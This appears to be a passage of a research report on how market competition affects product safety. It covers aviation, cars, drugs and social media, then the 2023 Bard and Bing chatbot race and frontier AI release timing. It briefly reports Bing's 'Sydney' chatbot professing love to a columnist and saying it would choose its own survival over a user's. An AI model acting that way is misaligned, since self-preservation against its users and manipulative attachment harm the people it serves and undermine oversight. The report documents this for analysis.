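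Competition is the best explanation for the tight schedule and the promise of little retraining. It explains the single sensor less well, since a monopolist could have made the same mistake, and a more independent regulator might have caught it. Airbus competed in the same market without a comparable failure, although it had started earlier and its jet had more room for large engines.

### The Ford Pinto

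In the late 1960s, Ford was losing buyers of small cars to Volkswagen and Japanese companies. It decided to build the Pinto, a car that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. In 1981, a California appeals court reviewing the best-known Pinto lawsuit described a rush project in which styling came before engineering. The fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. Prototypes leaked fuel in Ford's own crash tests, and the court listed improvements costing up to about $15 per car that Ford had not made.

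In 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, Ford engineers wrote a memo about fuel leaks in rollovers in response to a proposed federal rule. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. It compared a cost of $137 million, or $11 per vehicle, with benefits to society of $49.5 million, using the regulators' own figure of $200,000 per life. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that the memo calculated paying for deaths to be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. The memo was not about rear-end collisions, and the benefits it counted were not Ford's savings on lawsuits.

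Schwartz also found that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars, though worse than average for fires after rear collisions. Federal investigators linked 27 deaths to such collisions, while the magazine *Mother Jones* had claimed at least 500.

The facts still support part of the case against competition. Foreign rivals led to the limits on price and weight, which made even a cheap improvement unattractive. But many American cars had the fuel tank in the same place, and no federal standard covered rear collisions until the 1977 models. Such a standard removes the cost advantage of leaving out the part, because every manufacturer has to pay for it.

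### Vioxx and Celebrex

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, a few months after Celebrex, a similar drug from Searle and Pfizer. The makers of both drugs hoped to show that they were easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck spent about $160 million on advertising Vioxx to the public in 2000, and by 2003 the drug was bringing in $2.5 billion a year.

In a 2000 trial of about 8,000 patients, those taking Vioxx had fewer stomach problems than those taking naproxen, an older drug, but about five times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them. The published article also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, an omission the *New England Journal of Medicine* criticised in 2005. A later trial found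 about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

Competition for prescriptions probably mattered more than a rush to reach the market first, which explains little of this because Celebrex went on sale before Vioxx and the worst failures came after both drugs were available. Documents that congressional staff released in 2005 show that Merck told its sales force not to bring up the heart attack results with doctors. Any doubt about Vioxx could have led patients to switch to Celebrex. Still, a company without a direct rival would also have wanted to protect sales of $2.5 billion, since doctors could have gone back to prescribing the older drugs.

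Regulation was weak at this stage too. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Vioxx before sale, but it could not order Merck to change the label, so it had to negotiate a new warning, which appeared in April 2002. Neither Merck nor its rival had to run a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart.

The two drugs work in the same way, so they resemble the products with correlated risks in Choi and colleagues' model. In 2004, a trial found that high doses of Celebrex also raised the risk of heart problems, but a much larger trial in 2016 found that moderate doses were no more dangerous to the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen. Having a choice of similar products did not protect patients, because they could not tell which was safer.

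Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits over Vioxx, and in 2011 it paid another $950 million over its marketing of the drug. Together, the payments equal a little over two years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 level. Askell and colleagues credit regulation and liability with keeping drug companies careful. Both existed in this case, but they took effect years too late for many patients.

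### Social media companies and young users

Social media companies sell advertising, so they compete for their users' time. In 2021, the *New York Times* reported on a strategy memo in which Instagram staff warned that the company would lose its source of future users if it lost American teenagers. Instagram copied disappearing posts from Snapchat in 2016 and short videos from TikTok in 2020. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled that Instagram's owner, Meta, did not hold an illegal monopoly, partly because TikTok and YouTube compete with it for attention.

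Competition clearly influenced what these companies built, but its effect on safety is harder to isolate. A court filing that became public in November 2025 alleges that Meta delayed making teenagers' accounts private by default after its staff predicted that the change would drive away young users. Meta disputes the filing's claims. Even if the allegation is true, competition may not explain the delay, because a monopolist that sold advertising would also lose money when teenagers spent less time on its apps. Regulators played little part, since companies did not have to test a feature's effects on children before releasing it. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers' mental health.

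The courts began to impose large costs on social media companies in 2026. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended a federal trial in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reports that Meta also avoided a November trial by settling with two people who had sued it and Snap. Other cases continued after the settlement with the states, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

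Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the $17 billion is roughly one month's revenue. Only Meta has to add protections under the settlement, so teenagers who dislike them could move to an app with fewer. If they did, competition would weaken the remedy, and industry-wide rules would work better.

### Crash-test ratings and shared accident reports

Buyers can't tell by looking at a car how well it will protect them in a crash. The US government began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a tougher frontal test in 1995. When a similar European programme published its first results in 1997, carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did so within months. The American institute later found that drivers of cars rated good in its frontal test were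 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor.

Ratings can also encourage companies to improve only what the test measures. In 2012, the institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016, the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings for the driver. Only one protected the passenger equally well.

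Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and made its cars run more cleanly during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. Competition pushed carmakers to improve crash protection but also to cheat on emissions, perhaps because crash protection helps the buyer while low emissions mainly help other people.

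Airlines improved safety by sharing information about accidents and near misses. In 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports, so every airline can learn from them.

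Airlines lose little by sharing safety information, because they rarely compete on safety. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that passengers can't see how safe an airline is and so won't pay more for a safer one. A crash can also frighten people away from flying in general, so each airline benefits when its rivals are safe.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

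Competition seems most likely to improve safety when people can see the harm, when companies have to pay for it, when an independent body must approve the product before sale, and when dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. The industries differ on all of these:

| Industry | Visible harm | Liability | Independent approval before sale | Repeat customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes, after a crash | Strong | Yes, but manufacturers do some of the checks | Yes |
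| Cars | Mostly through tests and statistics | Strong | Not in the US | Yes, but years apart |
| Medicines | Often only in large trials | Strong | Yes | Yes |
| Social media | Slow and disputed | Weak until recently | No | Yes, daily |
| Frontier AI | Everyday errors, but not rare dangers | Mostly untested | Not in the US | Yes, daily |

Frontier AI companies have repeat customers, and business customers have already shifted their spending between companies. The risk of losing customers should discourage errors that hurt them, but it does much less to prevent harm to other people. The emissions tests show that it can make such harm worse. Drivers in New York were 11% less likely to return to a garage that had failed their car. An AI company could similarly lose customers if its model refused risky requests that a rival's model would carry out.

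The harm from AI is only partly visible. A plane crash leads to an investigation that can usually identify the cause, but the heart attacks caused by Vioxx looked like other heart attacks until a trial compared large groups of patients. If a criminal uses an AI model to plan a fraud or find a security flaw, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Published safety tests could make some of these dangers visible, as crash-test ratings did for cars, but companies might then improve only what the tests measure.

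Courts have not decided how far AI companies are liable for harm. Judging by the other industries, liability is slow even when it works. Merck's main settlement came three years after it withdrew Vioxx, and Meta's came a decade after Instagram copied Snapchat. A penalty years away may have little influence on a company trying to launch a month before its rival.

The clearest difference between AI and the industries with the strictest safety rules is that those industries need independent approval before they sell a product. The voluntary White House accord does not require companies to get a licence before they release a model. Approval would not be enough if the regulator depended on the companies, as the FAA partly did on Boeing, or had little power once a product was on sale, as the FDA did with Vioxx.

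AI companies could also share reports of accidents and near misses, as airlines do. They have a similar reason to do so, because one company's disaster could damage public trust in all of them. But an incident report might reveal how a company's unreleased models work. And if AI companies can compete on safety, as supporters of a race to the top believe, an AI company that admits its mistakes has more to lose than an airline does.

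## The 2023 contest between Microsoft and Google over search chatbots

Microsoft and Google both released AI chatbots in early 2023, against the advice of some of their own staff. Google is the more useful case for measuring a rival's effect because it had built similar chatbots years earlier and kept them in-house. We can compare what Google did with much the same technology before and after a competitor appeared.

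### What Google held back

Google announced the chatbots Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021 but offered neither for general use. Google considered Meena too risky to release, according to three people quoted in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 *New York Times* investigation.

Google's caution was partly commercial. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers posed a much bigger "reputational risk" to it, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

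Google handled about 93% of searches at the time and Microsoft's Bing just over 3% (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Like the incumbent in Reinganum's patent race model, Google therefore had less reason to hurry than Microsoft.

### The code red

Google's policy changed within nine days, according to *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the council of executives that reviewed new technology. Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, attended the meeting and described it in a recording that the *Times* reviewed. She recalled that Walker told the executives this was the company's priority, asked for their concerns,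 and then said, "Let's get in line." Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

On 21 December 2022, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the *New York Times* described an internal presentation that set out a "Green Lane" for faster ethics and fairness reviews and stated that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. The newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, also said that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. Meta faced similar pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that employees there were circulating memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

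The most specific evidence of a lower standard comes from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former employees. Google scores products on their readiness for launch. At a December meeting, Gennai said a product might need only 80% or 85% on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99%. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. Bloomberg did not report whether any product launched with the lower score.

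### Two announcements in two days

Microsoft had been preparing since before ChatGPT's release, and it was already competing with Google when it began. A 2019 email that became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google shows that Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year. In the summer of 2022, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, tried OpenAI's newest model and told every product team to adopt AI.

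On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a small version of LaMDA, in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). Google opened Bard to "trusted testers" and promised a public release within weeks. The next day, 7 February, Microsoft (2023) launched a limited preview of a new Bing with a chatbot built on an unreleased OpenAI model, later revealed to be GPT-4. Microsoft planned to admit millions of people from a waiting list in the following weeks.

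Nadella declared at the launch of the new Bing that the race in search started that day (Goldman, 2023, *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*). He told an interviewer that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), finance executives told investors that each extra percentage point of the search advertising market was a $2 billion opportunity, and that a company with a small share could experiment quickly. Microsoft also had little search revenue to lose if the chatbot gave bad answers.

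In Google's advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope in Chile had taken in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, shortly before a Google event on AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day, with its shares down as much as 9% (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). Google responded that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was beginning that week with outside testers. One analyst blamed the error on a rushed announcement.

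The share price fell not only because of Google's carelessness but also because the event disappointed investors, who feared that Microsoft was pulling ahead. They were disappointed partly because Google gave no date for adding the chatbot to search. Google's managers could have taken the fall as a reason to check more carefully or to launch sooner.

### The Sydney conversations

Early users found that the new Bing could become hostile or erratic in long conversations. On 14 February, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, said it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. It also told a student who had published its hidden instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

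On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long chats could confuse the model. The system sent the model the recent conversation along with each new message, so one strange exchange could influence the next. The limit probably did Microsoft little harm, because most users found their answers within five exchanges.

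Some users complained about the limit, and Microsoft soon loosened it. The Bing team announced a new limit of 6 exchanges per conversation and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By the end of March, users were reporting limits of 20 per conversation and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Microsoft said it was working on a way to restore longer chats responsibly.

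After the Roose conversation, Scott said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023). But Microsoft had already tested a version of the chatbot on the public. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called the user "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models, and that those tests had informed its later work. If so, Microsoft either missed the complaint, failed to fix the problem or accepted the risk, but no public document shows which.

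Microsoft tested the new Bing before launch. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), in late summer 2022 staff from Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to make GPT-4 produce harmful answers, and other teams later did the same with the Bing chatbot. That left about five months for testing, so lack of time is not an obvious explanation for the Sydney conversations. However, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too early, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

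Microsoft said in 2023 that a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4. But the *New Yorker* later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

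In 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified about the same test in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she thought the model posed no huge risk, but that companies needed reliable safety procedures before the technology became more powerful.

Microsoft was testing Sydney in India before ChatGPT existed, so those tests are weak evidence about the race that ChatGPT set off. Microsoft may have hurried to surprise Google, but no public account gives that as the reason for the missed review.

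### Warnings before and after the launches

Google asked its employees to try Bard before releasing it. Bloomberg saw messages in which one employee called Bard "a pathological liar" and another said that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, an employee posted that Bard was "worse than useless" and added, "please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that the answers were contradictory or wrong.

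In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. The *New York Times*' sources said she removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Both sides agree that the reviewers raised serious concerns and that Google went ahead.

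Bard opened to some users on 21 March. Google said it had kept the release small because of these debates, and added safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. In May, Pichai wrote that building AI responsibly was "the only race that really matters", according to PYMNTS.

About ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote that the technology behind the planned Bing chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. The team's breakup began before ChatGPT's release, and both Microsoft and Google were making large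 job cuts in early 2023, so competition was not the only possible reason for smaller ethics teams.

The Microsoft executive Sam Schillace made the clearest statement of the case for racing in a March 2023 email. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to focus at that moment on problems Microsoft could fix later. He argued that the first company to offer a product wins in the long term because it started first, sometimes by only a few weeks. He wrote the email a month after the Bing launch, so it shows how one executive thought about the race but doesn't explain why Microsoft launched when it did.

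### Did moving first pay?

Bing's early start did not win Microsoft much of the search market. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that Bing had reached 100 million daily users, but in October 2023 Fortune found that AI had produced few gains in market share. At the end of 2024, the analytics firm Statcounter put Google at just under 90% of searches and Bing at about 4%. Microsoft estimated that even a one-point gain in Bing's share of advertising would be worth about $2 billion. In 2023, Nadella described his earlier challenge to Google as "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*.

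Microsoft's wider bet on AI did much better. In *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, Meyer (2023) judged from that October's results that the bet was paying off for the company as a whole. By October 2025, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion. Microsoft made that gain by investing in OpenAI years before rivals understood the startup's value, and a slower Bing launch might not have reduced it.

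OpenAI gained the most from moving early, since ChatGPT kept its lead in users for years. Google released Bard almost four months after ChatGPT and six weeks after the new Bing, but it kept most of its search business. Alphabet's shares recovered from the February fall within about three months. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own after Google released its Gemini 3 model.

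These results count against Schillace's claim that a few weeks can decide the long-term winner, at least for a company as large as Google. But Google may have kept its customers partly because it hurried, so the results don't show that it could have waited another year.

### Google's later launches

In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Pichai said this would help Google build more capable systems more safely and responsibly. The merger ended a long-standing internal division, but also made it easier to turn research into products quickly.

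Some of the products that followed had obvious faults. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images, including Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the main cause was a lack of thorough testing.

In May 2024, Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are short AI-written answers above its search results. One answer recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently based on an old joke on Reddit, and another advised eating a small rock every day. Google said many of the strange answers shared online were fake or came from unusual searches. It also made more than a dozen changes, including limiting answers to nonsensical questions and the use of jokes and forum posts.

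Haste is a weaker explanation for the faults in AI Overviews than for those in Bard, because Google had tested AI Overviews with volunteers for a year. Its head of search, Liz Reid, said that nothing matched having millions of people try the feature with unexpected questions, much as Scott had said about Bing. A gradual release like Google's can find such faults without exposing everyone to them. Competition may have influenced when Google decided to end the trial.

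### How much the rival explains

Competition better explains how quickly Google released a chatbot than why it released one. ChatGPT competed with Google, but it also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. A company without rivals could have learned this from its own trial and then released a product, but it would have had much less reason to do so within four months or to lower its standards for launch.

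The reviewers' evaluation described Bard's dangers, and the January presentation included a plan to accept more risk as part of the response to ChatGPT. Together they come close to strong evidence that Google knowingly released a hazardous product because of a rival. But no public document both describes the dangers and gives ChatGPT as the reason to accept them, and neither newspaper established how much testing Google would have done without that competition.

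The known harm was small, mostly false answers and upset users. Microsoft could restrict Bing for everyone in a day because it ran the chatbot on its own servers, but restricting a model cannot undo a serious crime that it has already helped someone commit.

This episode is also unusually well documented because employees disagreed with the decisions and talked to reporters. Staff who persuade their managers to delay a launch have less reason to talk to the press. Google's decision to hold back Meena attracted little attention until after ChatGPT's release, when it looked like a mistake.

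## What release dates show about the intensity of the race

Outsiders rarely learn as much about a launch as they did about Bard and Bing, but they can always learn its date. With enough dates, we can measure how often a company launches, how soon a rival catches up, and whether launches coincide more often than they would by chance.

### What counts as a release

The results depend heavily on what counts as a release. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which counts every variant, lists 32 OpenAI releases in the 180 days to early November 2026. In the same period, OpenAI released two new versions of its strongest general-purpose model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include launches, small changes of tone, and safety fixes, such as an October 2025 update that helped GPT-5 recognise users in distress. If we counted all of these, a company that fixed problems quickly would appear to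 be racing.

A model can also have several dates. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. It released a preview of o1 four months after GPT-4o and the full model almost three months later.

The table shows the main launches of each company's strongest generally available model, dated from when customers could first use it. It leaves out smaller models and those built for coding. The dates come from company announcements, many of them collected by the research group Epoch AI, by the volunteer-run site endoflife.date, and in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026).

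| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 July), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) | Grok-1 (early Nov) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sept) | Claude 3 (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) | Gemini 1.5 (15 Feb), Gemini 2.0 (11 Dec) | Grok-2 (13 Aug) |
| 2025 | o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sept), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Grok-3 (17 Feb), Grok 4 (9 July), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov) |
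| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sept), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 Sept), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Carbon (late Oct) | Grok 4.3 Beta (17 Apr) |

### How the intervals have changed

A large acceleration in releases is clear only at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's launches were on average six months apart between GPT-4 and the preview of o1, and just under ten weeks apart between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's average gap fell from nearly four months between the first Claude and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a little over eight weeks between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2. Google's gaps up to February 2026 ranged from ten weeks to ten months, with no steady trend. xAI released Grok-3 six months after Grok-2, and Grok 4 a little under five months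 after Grok-3.

Expectations about release speed have changed too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* described the company's release pace as having fallen behind its rivals'.

Other counts show a similar pattern. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) found that by June 2026 Anthropic had roughly tripled its yearly rate of major releases, to six, while OpenAI had more than doubled its own, to five. The same analysis gave Meta a rate of zero, although Epoch AI dates Meta's Muse Spark to April 2026. SwiftAlerts cautions that AI speeding up its own development could explain faster releases, but so could more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often. Any of these could happen at a company without rivals.

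In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) pooled flagship releases from seven companies and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 days in 2025. Part of that fall reflects new entrants such as xAI, because ten companies that each launch twice a year produce gaps half as long as five companies do.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how long each company took to beat its own best score on a benchmark, using results from 2023 to 2026. The median was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI and 3.6 for Google. The companies look more alike on this measure than in the launch counts, but each median covers the whole period, so it can't show whether the pace increased.

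### How soon rivals catch up

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release. Four companies then released models near or above its level within four weeks (Willison, 2024, *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*). No model has led for as long since, and the closest, OpenAI's o1, led for a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

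These short leads are the best evidence from release dates that the race is intense, since firms in patent-race models try hardest when they are nearly level. But they don't prove that any company hurried. Companies with similar chips and methods would reach similar results at similar times even if they ignored each other. Some changes of leader may also be noise, because the top models' margins of error overlap.

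### Launches timed against a rival

A counter-launch is a release or announcement timed to precede, match or answer a rival's. The clearest case since 2023 is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Google had announced the conference date in March. In September 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch first and draw attention away from Google. A wrongful-death lawsuit filed in 2025, which OpenAI is contesting, alleges that Altman brought the launch forward from later in the year for this reason. This evidence of intent is specific, but it comes from unnamed sources and an allegation that has not been tested in court.

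OpenAI's response to a rival is also documented in December 2025, though its effect on the release date is less certain. On 1 December, 13 days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. OpenAI could not have trained a frontier model in ten days, so the code red could have affected only the final stages of work. Those stages matter for safety because they include much of the pre-release testing.

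*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists four major models released within 25 days: xAI's Grok 4.1, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and finally GPT-5.2. Each briefly ranked first on some benchmarks.

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch, but either could have held a finished model until its rival released one. The timing alone can't show whether one did. The table would leave out this case because GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model.

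The two companies again launched models on the same day, 22 September. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (Riley, 2026) presented OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna as a reply to Anthropic. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) called the timing a sign of heated rivalry but reported no evidence that either company chose the date because of the other. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to launch then, since it often follows a flagship with cheaper versions. It did so 12 days after GPT-5.4 in March, and the gap in September was 19 days.

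Some apparent coincidences in release dates come from counting releases loosely. 吕 (2026), in *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, paired Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 with an OpenAI release on 7 October. OpenAI's release was mainly a new interface for GPT-6, and Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier that Haiku 5.5 was coming.

In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) notes that the two models had the same basic prices. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), described a customer's leaked usage record that showed GPT-6.2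 Astra already in use about a week before Fable 5.2 came out. If the record is genuine, Fable 5.2 influenced OpenAI's advertising, and perhaps the model's price and release date, but not the decision to build it.

### How often launches coincide by chance

Suppose each company makes 12 launches a year on random days, which is close to OpenAI's number in 2026 if we include smaller models and coding models. A rival's launch falls within a day of a given launch if it lands on the same day, the day before or the day after. The chance that at least one of a rival's 12 launches does so is 1 − (362/365)¹², or about 9%. With four rivals making 48 launches in total, the chance is 1 − (362/365)⁴⁸, or about one third. About four of each company's 12 launches would therefore fall within a day of a rival's by chance.

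However, companies do not choose launch days at random. Of the 11 launches by OpenAI and Anthropic in the table for 2026, seven were on a Thursday, three on a Tuesday and one on a Monday. If each company made 12 launches a year and used every day of the week, the two would share a date 0.4 times a year on average, and the chance of at least two shared dates in a year would be about 6%. If they used only Tuesdays and Thursdays, the average would rise to 1.4 and the chance to about 40%. The same-day launches of February and September, which fell on a Thursday and a Tuesday, are therefore weak evidence of deliberate timing.

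A proper test would start from a fixed list of releases, so that nobody could pick only the ones that coincided. A list made for another purpose would be best, such as the 47 releases in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which studies how markets react to new models. Researchers could then shuffle each company's launches many times among plausible dates and see how often the shuffled launches coincided as closely as the real ones. The shuffling would have to account for weekdays, holidays and busy seasons, and leave launches at a company's own conference on their actual dates, because Google would release models at its May event whatever its rivals did.

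Conferences can also help researchers tell whether a company timed a launch deliberately, because a company can plan to launch just before a rival's event only if it knows the date. If launches clustered before announced conferences but not before surprise releases, deliberate timing would be the more likely explanation, though leaks about surprise releases would make the difference less clear. For stronger evidence, researchers would need internal records of the launch date a company had planned before it learned of its rival's plans.

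One pair of companies would have too few coinciding launches to give a quick answer. If each company launched 12 times a year, chance alone would produce about 1.1 cases a year of the two launching within a day of each other. Even if rivalry doubled that number, researchers would need about seven years of data to have a good chance of detecting the increase. They could pool many pairs of companies, but a shared cause, such as a new generation of chips, could then lead several companies to launch at the same time.

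### Why frequent launches need not mean less testing

More frequent launches can mean smaller updates. Epoch AI finds that the best capability score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a company that launches every six months improves by about 7 points each time, and one that launches every ten weeks by less than 3. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each scored about 2.5 points more than the previous main model. Some launches include hardly anything new to test. For example, OpenAI's o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card for the safety details.

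Small improvements still add up, and Epoch AI also found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. Some tests take about as long for a small update as for a large one. Thirty days of outside testing would take up 16% of a six-month interval between releases but 43% of a ten-week one. A company could keep those 30 days by testing one model while it trained the next, or it could cut them, and we couldn't tell which from the release dates.

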